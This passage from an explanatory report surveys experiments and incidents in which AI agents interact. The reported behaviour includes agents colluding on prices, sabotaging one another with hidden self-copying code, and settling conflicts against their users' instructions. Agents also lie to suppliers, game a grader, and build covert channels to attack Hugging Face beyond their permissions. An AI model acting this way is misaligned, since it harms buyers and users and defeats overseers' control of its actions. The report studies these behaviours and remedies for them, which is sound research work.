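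The wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. When the instructions pointed out that charging less than the competitor usually brings more sales, prices averaged 1.69. When they instead repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability, prices were substantially higher and the sellers earned close to monopoly profits. Wording also mattered in auctions, where competing bidders should bid nearly the full value of the item. Bidders kept an average profit of 11.5% of that value when their instructions stressed that low bids mean low payments, and 0.6% when the instructions stressed that high bids win more often.

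None of these phrases is an instruction to collude, so a company could accidentally raise its prices through its choice of words. A price measured with one set of instructions also may not hold for another, which limits what any one experiment shows. The agents also don't always respond as theory predicts. Fish and colleagues told some sellers that earlier profit is always better than later profit, which should weaken collusion by making retaliation matter less, but the average price only fell from 1.689 to 1.685.

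To find out why the agents avoided cutting prices, the researchers went back to early rounds of finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it did without the change. This is good evidence that concern about price wars was part of the reason the agents avoided price cuts. The agents also tended to respond to a competitor's price cut by charging less themselves for several rounds, as the Q-learning algorithms did.

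In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. After two years of progress in AI, the average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive price of 1.47. The sellers earned about 43% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn, which seems to be less than GPT-4 earned with the same instructions.

Anthropic tested Claude agents in a Bertrand game with three to eight sellers, each paying the same wholesale price and trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

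The agreed minimum prices are strong evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because competing shops that sell identical toasters would also charge the same price. Telling collusion from competition here depends on how far the price stayed above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report.

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied two LLM agents acting as firms, each deciding how much of two products to sell. Without communicating, each agent tended to withdraw from the product that its rival could make more cheaply. This may reduce production costs, but it leaves the buyers of each product with a single seller.

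More capable models don't necessarily collude less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, while Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. Fable 5 may have formed more cartels because it interacted with the other agents much more overall.

### Sellers that run on different models

Most of these experiments used copies of one model, but real competitors may buy their software from different companies. Copies might more easily settle on the same price and predict one another's reactions. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this in a version of the same market with four sellers, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies, with reasoning set to the minimum, and ran each combination 20 times for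 200 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Average share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The figure for GPT is negative because its sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, not because the sellers competed. The high prices hurt the sellers as well as the buyers.

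Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion. Across all the combinations, sellers in mixed markets earned 31% of the extra profit and those in single-model markets earned 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. The market with one seller of each kind looks much more competitive, but after Lee corrected for making seven such comparisons, a gap this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Which models took part mattered more than whether they were mixed. Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00 and tended to hold prices up, while Claude sellers opened at 2.50 and followed their rivals down.

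In mixed markets, DeepSeek sellers earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The sellers that raised the price didn't gain the most from it. The others priced a few cents below Gemini and took more of the sales.

It is also unclear whether Lee's sellers were colluding in the economists' sense. After round 30, Gemini and Claude agents responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only about one time in five. With so little retaliation, a seller might have earned more by undercutting, so not trying it could have been a mistake rather than a strategy. However, Lee counted undercuts as small as one cent, and a larger cut might have provoked a stronger response.

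All these markets were simulations, with a fixed set of sellers and no regulator. Evidence from the German petrol stations provides a partial check. Lee notes that margins in markets with two competitors rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This suggests that interaction between the programs matters in real markets too.

### When serving the seller harms the buyer

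An agent that keeps a shop's prices high is aligned in the thin sense, because it acts for the shop's owner. Faithful agents hurt their own principals in the fishing game, but in pricing they can help their principals and hurt buyers, so each owner may be satisfied with an agent that contributes to a bad result.

Explicit agreements, however, can get the owner into legal trouble. Liability under antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and the messages in Anthropic's private channel would be the kind of evidence prosecutors look for. Most owners would not want their agents to commit a crime for them, so an agent that fixes prices in writing may be misaligned even in the thin sense. Silent price matching is harder to prohibit and harder for an owner to notice.

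An honest business owner can't rule out collusion by asking the model. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers. It answered that it wouldn't, although GPT-4 agents had already colluded in their experiments. The answer may have referred only to explicit cartels, which the agents did avoid, but an owner would probably take it as a broader assurance.

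Agents that keep prices high can also leave the seller worse off. In 4 of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, the price got stuck at 3.00, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing. The agents described this as a stable, cooperative equilibrium. Buyers and sellers both lost, so this was a failure of skill rather than successful collusion.

### Shared resources

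When AI agents share a resource, most people want them to show restraint. *Cooperate or Collapse* introduced GovSim, an early test of whether language-model agents would do so. In GovSim, five agents running on the same model share a resource, such as a stock of fish, that grows back if they leave enough of it. They can discuss what to do before each decides how much to take.

Suppose five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month. They can safely take 50 tonnes a month in total, or 10 each. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain, and these grow back to 50. Taking even 10 each the next month would empty the lake.

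*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) reports that all but the most powerful models failed to manage a shared resource sustainably, and even the best one kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents may have been greedy, or they may have failed to work out the consequences. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a way to distinguish the two, by telling each agent in one sentence how much everyone can take before the resource shrinks. An improvement would point to poor foresight, because the sentence does the calculation for the agents without giving them a reason to be less greedy.

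These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2024 or earlier. Researchers still use the simulation to study harder questions. For example, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examines whether agents can change their own rules during a collapse.

Anthropic's job queue, which accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests, is a more recent example of overuse. The agents' similarity probably made the rush more uniform, but any agents would have had the same incentive to send more requests. Suppose ten agents share a system that accepts 100 jobs an hour, picked at random from the requests. If each agent asks once a second, each gets about 10 jobs accepted. If one agent starts asking 30 times a second, it gets about 77, and the others get fewer than 3 each. If all ten do this, each gets about 10 again, but the system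 handles 30 times as much traffic.

Unlike the GovSim agents, the agents sharing the queue couldn't negotiate, so the experiment doesn't show that current models would overuse a resource after talking about it. Anthropic also describes only one run in detail, which isn't enough to show how common such flooding is.

Agents that can communicate don't always cooperate. Anthropic also had agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with communication, and they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. A pricing game with only a high and a low price has the same structure, yet Claude agents in the pricing experiment cooperated almost immediately. So these agents don't have a fixed tendency to cooperate or compete that a developer could measure in one game and use to predict their behavior in another.

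The details of the game may explain the difference. If players know which round is the last, each gains by defecting in it because there are no later rounds to affect. Knowing this, they have less reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same applies to each earlier round. Anthropic doesn't report the payoffs or the number of rounds, so the agents may have reasoned badly or responded sensibly to a game with a known end.

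### Three agents with conflicting instructions

Agents can also come into conflict because their principals want incompatible things. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, which ran on a shared machine. One had to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

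All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work while protecting their own, and this escalated. Agents interfered with one another's programs and access, disguised their actions and wrote malicious code that copied itself.

Anthropic classified the endings in four ways:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent gave up.
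- Truce: all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- No settlement: the conflict was still unresolved after four hours.

With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly reached some kind of settlement within two hours. A forum post, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, ranks Sonnet 5 second to Mythos 5 for truces, ahead of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic concludes that the ability to make peace doesn't simply follow from general capability.

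The 98% figure describes only how the conflicts ended. In some episodes, a Mythos agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce, and Anthropic counted these as truces. A more capable agent can also use force sooner, so a company might suffer considerable damage before its agents reach a truce.

The sabotage is a failure of alignment even in the thin sense, because someone who asks for a program in Rust almost certainly doesn't want an attack on a colleague's account. A developer could test a single agent for this behaviour by staging interference with its work. But this test would not show how the conflict develops, because each agent's retaliation confirms the others' belief that they are under attack.

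The design makes conflict much more likely than usual. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that the researchers chose contradictory tasks and gave the agents full control of the shared machine, two conditions that rarely occur together in ordinary use. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, but gives no details of those cases. The experiment therefore gives evidence about what Claude models do once such a conflict begins, but almost none about how often one begins.

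### Truces that overruled the users

In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in and decide. One Opus 4.8 agent admitted, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", referring to a hidden background program.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the matter themselves with a contest to see which language performed best. The Rust agent favoured this partly because it expected to win, and in its private reasoning it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", or picking a measure that suited it. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for.

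*The Agents Called a Truce* argues that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed, because two of the three users lost what they had asked for without having any say. Sourbut and colleagues' distinction between cooperation problems and control problems fits this case well, since the agents solved the first kind by creating the second.

The loss alone isn't evidence of bad alignment, because the three instructions were incompatible and at least two users would have been disappointed however well their agents behaved. The contest also ended the sabotage and avoided more damage. If no human had been available, it might have been a sensible temporary arrangement, provided the users could reverse it later.

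But the choice of language belonged to the users, even if their agents negotiated it. The user who asked for Go may have done so because everyone on the team knows it, which a performance test doesn't measure. Agents in other episodes took a better option and stopped to ask for a human. The Rust agent served its own user most effectively, but by concealing why it preferred the test. Other people's agents would have good reason not to trust an agent that negotiates dishonestly, even if it does so out of loyalty to its principal.

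All the negotiators in each episode were copies of one model, which may have made agreement easier. An agent from another company might reject the contest or ignore the result. Even Claude models don't always keep their agreements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes Opus 5 breaking truces in a simulated vending business.

Training agents to stick to their instructions more firmly might stop them from conceding so easily, but it could also prolong the fighting. Anderson raises the related concern that pressure to resist exploitation by other agents could make an agent more attached to its current goal and less corrigible. Referring the conflict to the users avoids that trade-off, but only if the agents recognise early that the others are also following instructions. None of the models in this experiment recognised this at first.

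## Experiments on remedies: changing the agents or changing the rules

A developer can try to prevent conflict and collusion by training agents differently. The operator of a market or platform can change the rules under which agents interact, for example by fining sellers that collude. Both approaches have had some success in experiments.

### Why single-agent training falls short

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to higher rewards. With one agent, developers normally assume that the environment is stationary, meaning that the same action in the same situation keeps the same chances of success. This assumption fails when other agents are learning too. In the fishing game, while agent 2 limits its catch, agent 1 may learn that overfishing earns 5 million. Agent 2 then learns from its losses and overfishes too, which cuts agent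 1's earnings from overfishing to 1 million. If agent 1 treats agent 2 as part of the environment, it will adapt to the change but won't learn that its own overfishing caused it.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that language models become selfish when trained to maximise their own rewards. They trained models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, on three two-player games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every model at first earned more than purely selfish players would, but lost that advantage during training. The models also ended up playing selfishly in the other two games.

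An alternative is to reward every agent for the group's total. This removes the conflict during training but creates a credit assignment problem, because a shared reward doesn't show which agents earned it. If ten agents' contributions vary independently and by similar amounts, the total has ten times the variance of a single contribution, so an agent needs roughly ten times as many trials to detect the effect of its own actions. An agent that does nothing also gets the same reward as one that does all the work. Developers can estimate how the total would have changed without each agent, but agents can then learn to exploit errors in the estimates.

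### From LOLA to Advantage Alignment

In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, a method that takes the other agent's learning into account. An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters θ₁ to maximise its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the other agent's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change the other agent would make in its next learning step if it were an ordinary learner. LOLA therefore favours behaviour that teaches the other agent to cooperate.

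In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. But doubling the number of parameters quadruples the computing resources LOLA needs, so Piche and colleagues consider it impractical for language models.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that takes less computation and doesn't simulate the other agent's learning step. It uses each agent's advantage, the difference between the reward it can expect after the actions just taken and the reward it could expect on average in that situation. The method assumes that every agent learns to maximise its own reward, and that the other agent chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the reward it expects from that action. The other agent therefore chooses actions with higher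 expected reward more often.

Ordinary training changes the probability of agent 1's action at step t in proportion to its advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment replaces this with

A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ × [γA₁(t−1) + γ²A₁(t−2) + …] × A₂(t)

Here γ is the discount factor, A₂(t) is the other agent's advantage, and β sets the weight of the extra term. The square bracket adds up agent 1's past advantages, giving recent ones the most weight. The extra term favours actions that help agent 2 if agent 1 has been doing well, and actions that hurt agent 2 if agent 1 has been doing badly.

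For example, suppose γ is 0.9, β is 1, and restraint has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +3 for agent 2. If agent 1's advantage in the previous step was +2 and there were no earlier steps, the bracket equals 1.8 and the extra term is 0.9 × 1.8 × 3 = 4.86. A* is then 3.86, so training makes restraint more likely even though its advantage for agent 1 is negative. If the previous advantage was −2 instead, A* is −5.86 and training makes restraint less likely, so agent 1 learns to return both help and harm.

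Duque and colleagues also proved that the extra term is zero when the agents are at an equilibrium. The method therefore won't push agents away from stable cooperation, but it also won't move them out of permanent mutual defection, which is an equilibrium too.

They tested the method with small neural networks in four games:

- Repeated prisoner's dilemma: the agents learned something close to tit-for-tat.
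- Coin Game: two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. Any coin earns 1 point, but an agent loses 3 if the other takes a coin of its colour. The trained agents cooperated with one another, and agents that always defected couldn't exploit them.
- Negotiation Game: two agents divide items that they value differently. Agents trained on their own rewards demanded everything. Agents trained on the total did well together, but selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment avoided both problems.
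- Commons Harvest: seven agents pick apples, which don't grow back if no other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played with two agents that overharvested. The copies scored 1.63, on a scale where agents acting at random score 0. The next best method scored 0.94.

The apple result is probably better than a typical training run would give, because Duque and colleagues followed a contest's rules by reporting the best of ten trained agents.

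### Teaching language models to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Their hardest test was a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two agents repeatedly divide ten coins. Each round, each agent privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Each agent sends one message, then states how many coins it wants. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

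An even split every round gives each agent an average of 27.5, whereas giving all the coins to whoever values them most gives each an average of 50. The second arrangement requires honesty about the hands and trust that the other agent will give way when its turn comes. The table shows the average score per round for three kinds of training:

| What training rewarded | Paired with an agent trained the same way | Against a selfish agent | The selfish agent's score |
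|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only (selfish) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both agents' total reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Own reward with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment captured much of the gain from cooperation and lost little to selfish agents. But when paired with agents trained on the total reward, they took more than their share, scoring 44.9 to the other agents' 37.1.

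The researchers then trained new selfish agents to beat a fixed opponent. An agent trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, learned to claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model conceded. Agents trained against an opponent that had itself been trained with Advantage Alignment learned to cooperate, because nothing else earned more.

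The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in selfish play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text. The games had only two players. Training also requires the other agents' advantages. A developer can calculate these for copies of its own model, but a competitor is unlikely to share them. The agent doesn't need them once it is trained.

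More recent work relaxes some of these limits. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for larger groups, in which the extra term adds up the advantages of all the other agents. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser, 2026) drops the built-in assumptions about how others learn and trains sequence models, the class that includes language models, against a varied mix of partners. The agents learned to adapt to each partner during a game. This adaptation made them vulnerable to extortion, and the pressure they put on one another led them to cooperate. If the result holds for large language models, ordinary training with enough different partners might produce cooperation.

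The ability to influence how others learn also has harmful uses. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents steered their partners' learning both towards cooperation and towards outcomes that benefited only themselves. Reciprocity can also harm outsiders. Advantage Alignment teaches agents to behave much like the pricing algorithms that retaliated against price cuts, so using it in a market could produce more effective cartels.

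### Side effects in Vending-Bench Arena

Developers also want their agents to resist cheats and hard bargainers, but training for this can make the agents dishonest. The clearest case comes from Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs simulation in which an agent runs a vending-machine business and tries to make as much money as possible. In the Arena version, according to Futurism, competing agents run machines at the same location.

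Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how several Claude models, including Opus 4.7, formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 attributes part of this to Opus 4.7's training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, and left the training out of Opus 4.8.

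Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking by Opus 4.8 in the simulation, but the model was much worse at business than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and accepted supplier prices roughly twice as high.

Andon Labs still found price-fixing after Anthropic removed the training, though less often, so Anderson's claim that the bad behaviours disappeared is too strong. In one run, the agent considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed collusion, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. When Opus 4.8 did refuse to behave unethically, Andon Labs thought it seemed afraid of the consequences, whereas earlier models had more often given ethical reasons.

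Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't show exactly how much the training mattered. At its highest setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects this filled its memory and made it forget earlier events. At a lower setting it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7, so removing the training probably explains only part of the decline.

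A commentary, *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, suggests another drawback. Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to some forms of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. The commentary attributes this to the missing training against hostile agents. This explanation is plausible but is an inference, and tests of web browsing showed a different pattern.

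The improvement in honesty didn't last. Andon Labs caught the later model Fable 5 lying to a supplier about a cheaper rival quote and planning to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 set a Vending-Bench record while inventing supplier bids. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it was working on training to improve business skills without harming ethical behaviour.

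### What each kind of training may encourage

Anderson expects other kinds of multi-agent training to have side effects too:

| What training rewards | Possible side effects |
|---|---|
| The group's success | Agents defer too readily to other agents, collude, or send terse messages that people can't follow |
| Each agent's estimated contribution | Agents let others do the work, claim false credit, or hide their work so that others can't take credit for it |
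| Doing better than competitors | Agents start conflicts, exploit others, seek power over them, or resist correction |

The evidence for these effects is uneven. Results from Vending-Bench support the warning about competition. For cooperative training, Anderson cites OpenAI's belief that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to others. The side effects of rewarding individual contributions are only predictions.

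A developer might try to prevent the side effects by having another language model penalise bad behaviour during training. Anderson argues that this won't solve the problem, because agents will learn to hide bad behaviour from this grader as long as it helps them earn high rewards. They might even cooperate to hide it. This objection is weaker when the grader can check results, such as whether a customer received a refund, than when it sees only what the agents say.

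### Fining sellers that divide the market

An operator that changes the rules needs to observe what the agents do and give them a reason to behave differently, but it doesn't have to get this balance right in every agent. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in a Cournot market, where companies choose how much to sell and the price falls as total supply rises. They reused the set-up in which Lin and colleagues found that two language-model sellers tend to divide two products between them.

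The researchers compared three conditions:

- No rules: each agent tried to maximise its profit.
- A written ban: each agent's instructions also included a text forbidding collusion and market division, which nobody enforced.
- Enforced rules: a conventional program watched public sales data for signs of collusion, such as each company concentrating on one product. It issued warnings first, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could finally suspend a company. Companies that returned to competing could earn credits to reduce their penalties.

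A self-interested agent has reason to comply if

pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the probability of a penalty, S is its expected cost and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. If collusion brings in an extra $100 and the chance of a penalty is 50%, the penalty has to cost at least $200. An operator can therefore make up for weak detection with larger fines.

The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. Each condition had 90 runs. The researchers scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), according to how far the companies specialised and how far one company dominated each product, compared with the competitive equilibrium.

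| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average score by 1.28 points compared with no rules, and the score fell for all six pairs. The drop is large, also about 1.28 times the typical spread between runs. The written ban had no reliable effect, and with two GPT-5 Mini sellers the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Vaid similarly found that marking a cheat as rejected did little to stop other agents from copying it. The three models used as sellers were all small or fast versions from 2025, and stronger models may follow a written ban more reliably.

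The rules mostly corrected collusion after it had begun. The program penalised or warned at least one company in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines in total. In a real market, some collusion would occur before enforcement took effect, and someone would have to pay for constant monitoring.

The study's main weakness is that it used the same two measures, specialisation and market dominance, to trigger penalties and to score collusion. Agents could have learned to keep these measures low while limiting competition in other ways. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds. Lower profits are some evidence that competition increased, but the fines also reduced profits, so the prices buyers paid would be a better test.

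The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices sent with them, which told the companies each round whether they were under review and how to return to good standing. Sending the same notices without fines would show how much the fines added.

### Contracts, mediators and reputations

Fines need an authority that can impose them. Agents can also agree to arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile, provided someone can carry them out. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four such arrangements across six language models and four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. All the models consistently defected when the unmodified games were played once.

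In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The arrangements change the game as follows:

- Repetition: the same players meet again, as in the repeated fishing game.
- Reputation: players keep changing partners but can see how each new partner behaved before.
- Mediation: players can let a trusted third party choose for them. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Two players who delegate get 2 each, and one who backs out gets at most 1.
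- Contracts: players agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a lone defector must pay the other player 1.5, both end up with 1.5. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, because it earns 2 instead of 1.5 against a cooperator and 1.5 instead of 1 against a defector.

Contracts and mediation worked best. Repeated play became much less effective when the agents' partners varied, which is a serious limitation for agents that mostly deal with strangers.

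Tewolde and colleagues also simulated competition in which models that earned more became more common. This increased cooperation under the new arrangements, whereas in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma it favours defection. The models mostly justified their choices by self-interest, so the arrangements don't depend on agents being kind. This is an advantage over training agents to be moral or instructing them to cooperate, which works only if developers or users choose to do it.

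The simulation in these games carries out every contract and mediator's decision perfectly, while real agents may dispute what happened or refuse to pay. Cooperation in the games also harms nobody outside them. In a market, the same kind of contract could hold a cartel together by making sellers pay compensation for cutting prices, so whoever enforces agreements between agents has to decide which ones to refuse.

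### Who has to be in control

The remedies put different demands on the people who use them:

| Remedy | Who applies it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | An agent's developer | The other agents' rewards during training |
| Removing harmful training | An agent's developer | Evidence of which training caused the harm |
| Monitoring and fines | The operator of a market or platform | Data on every agent's conduct and the power to penalise it |
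| Contracts and mediation | The agents or their principals, by agreement | A third party they trust to carry out the arrangement |

A company that owns all the agents can use any of these remedies. Organisations that share rules and infrastructure can agree on a monitor or a mediator, though each may worry about revealing its data. In an open environment with no central authority, fines and contracts are hard to enforce, so the outcome depends heavily on how developers choose to train their agents.

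The scores from Trust-and-Split suggest when a self-interested developer would choose Advantage Alignment, assuming every other agent is either selfish or trained with Advantage Alignment. If all the others are selfish, a selfish agent scores slightly higher than an Advantage Alignment agent (27.5 against 26.2). If all the others use Advantage Alignment, an agent that also uses it scores 41.6, compared with 30.0 for a selfish one. On these averages, Advantage Alignment becomes the better choice once more than about 10% of the other agents use it. The exact threshold applies only to this game, and training runs varied a lot. But a developer that adopts Advantage Alignment first may gain nothing until others follow, so choosing a training method is itself a coordination problem.

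## What incidents and live trials show

The experiments so far took place in games and tasks that researchers built, so the agents may have misbehaved because the researchers set them up to. Live trials and incidents partly address this concern. In a live trial, researchers give agents real software and let people interact with them freely. In an incident, agents do something harmful that nobody set out to study.

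### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a live trial from February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers talked to six agents over two weeks and tried to make them misbehave. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory, their own virtual machines and access to Discord, a chat service where they could talk to people and, in some cases, each other. Four agents ran on the openly available model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

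Many of the failures involved one agent and one person. A researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its owner's email set-up. It then claimed the secret was gone, but the email was still in the online mailbox. Another agent refused to give a researcher a social security number, then forwarded the whole email that contained it. In both cases the agent obeyed someone who wasn't its principal. These failures of single-agent alignment and security could happen even if no other agent existed.

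In the clearest test of two agents together, a researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to keep replying to each other. They did so for about an hour, using up computing resources and designing a coordination protocol that nobody had requested. But Ash also wasted resources alone. When a researcher asked it to monitor a file, it left two programs running with no instruction to stop. In another attempt, Flux mistook its own posts for those of a second copy of itself and began publishing its source code to compare the two. Ash worked out what was wrong but didn't intervene.

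An earlier false alarm shows how hard live systems are to interpret. The agents Ash and Flux seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and Flux's owner panicked and shut it down. The researchers later learned that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

Ash posted its version of the deleted email incident on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The accusation was false, since the person who shared the secret had asked Ash to delete it. Testing Ash alone would not have revealed this problem, because it depended on how another agent read the post.

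Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that such failures occur, not how often. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used their tools for acting unprompted. The researchers also let strangers talk to the agents, against the advice of the software's developers. The trial is therefore better evidence about agents exposed to hostile people than about groups of agents acting on their own.

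### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated separately. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

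In the test, each agent had to attack a practice program and retrieve a piece of hidden data. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but those that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal service. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

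Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents had already worked out the hidden data, but they believed the automatic grader would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. According to OpenAI, the attack gained them nothing, because its version of the grader never made that check.

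The group divided up the work. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the rest. One was reluctant to give up its remaining budget, but apparently agreed after another urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of agents.

METR judged that the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. But the agents often coordinated badly. They interfered with each other's work, ignored requests to pause and sometimes impersonated one another by accident. Some began signing their messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation, but at least one agent trusted a signature without checking it.

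In Vaid's experiments on cheating, the researcher gave the agents a shared record, but here the agents created a channel themselves even though OpenAI tried to keep them apart. They had already done so during training in May. Some OpenAI staff noticed messages between agents that month, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July didn't realise how much the messages mattered. They rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and agents in the next round of tests began communicating again within about a day. Developers therefore can't assume that agents are isolated just because nobody gave them a way to communicate.

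### Why the agents joined in

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One explained why it would carry on anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it thought it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. A third agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the second agent went ahead as if someone in charge had approved.

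These examples suggest that some agents treated their peers' behaviour or instructions as permission. To find out what motivated agents more generally, METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the grader or get access to it | 97 |
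| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Help peers or the group | 21 |

Nearly all the agents had a reason related to passing the test, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. However, the list of reasons has no category for agents that joined because others were already doing it, so it doesn't show how common that reason was. METR also didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

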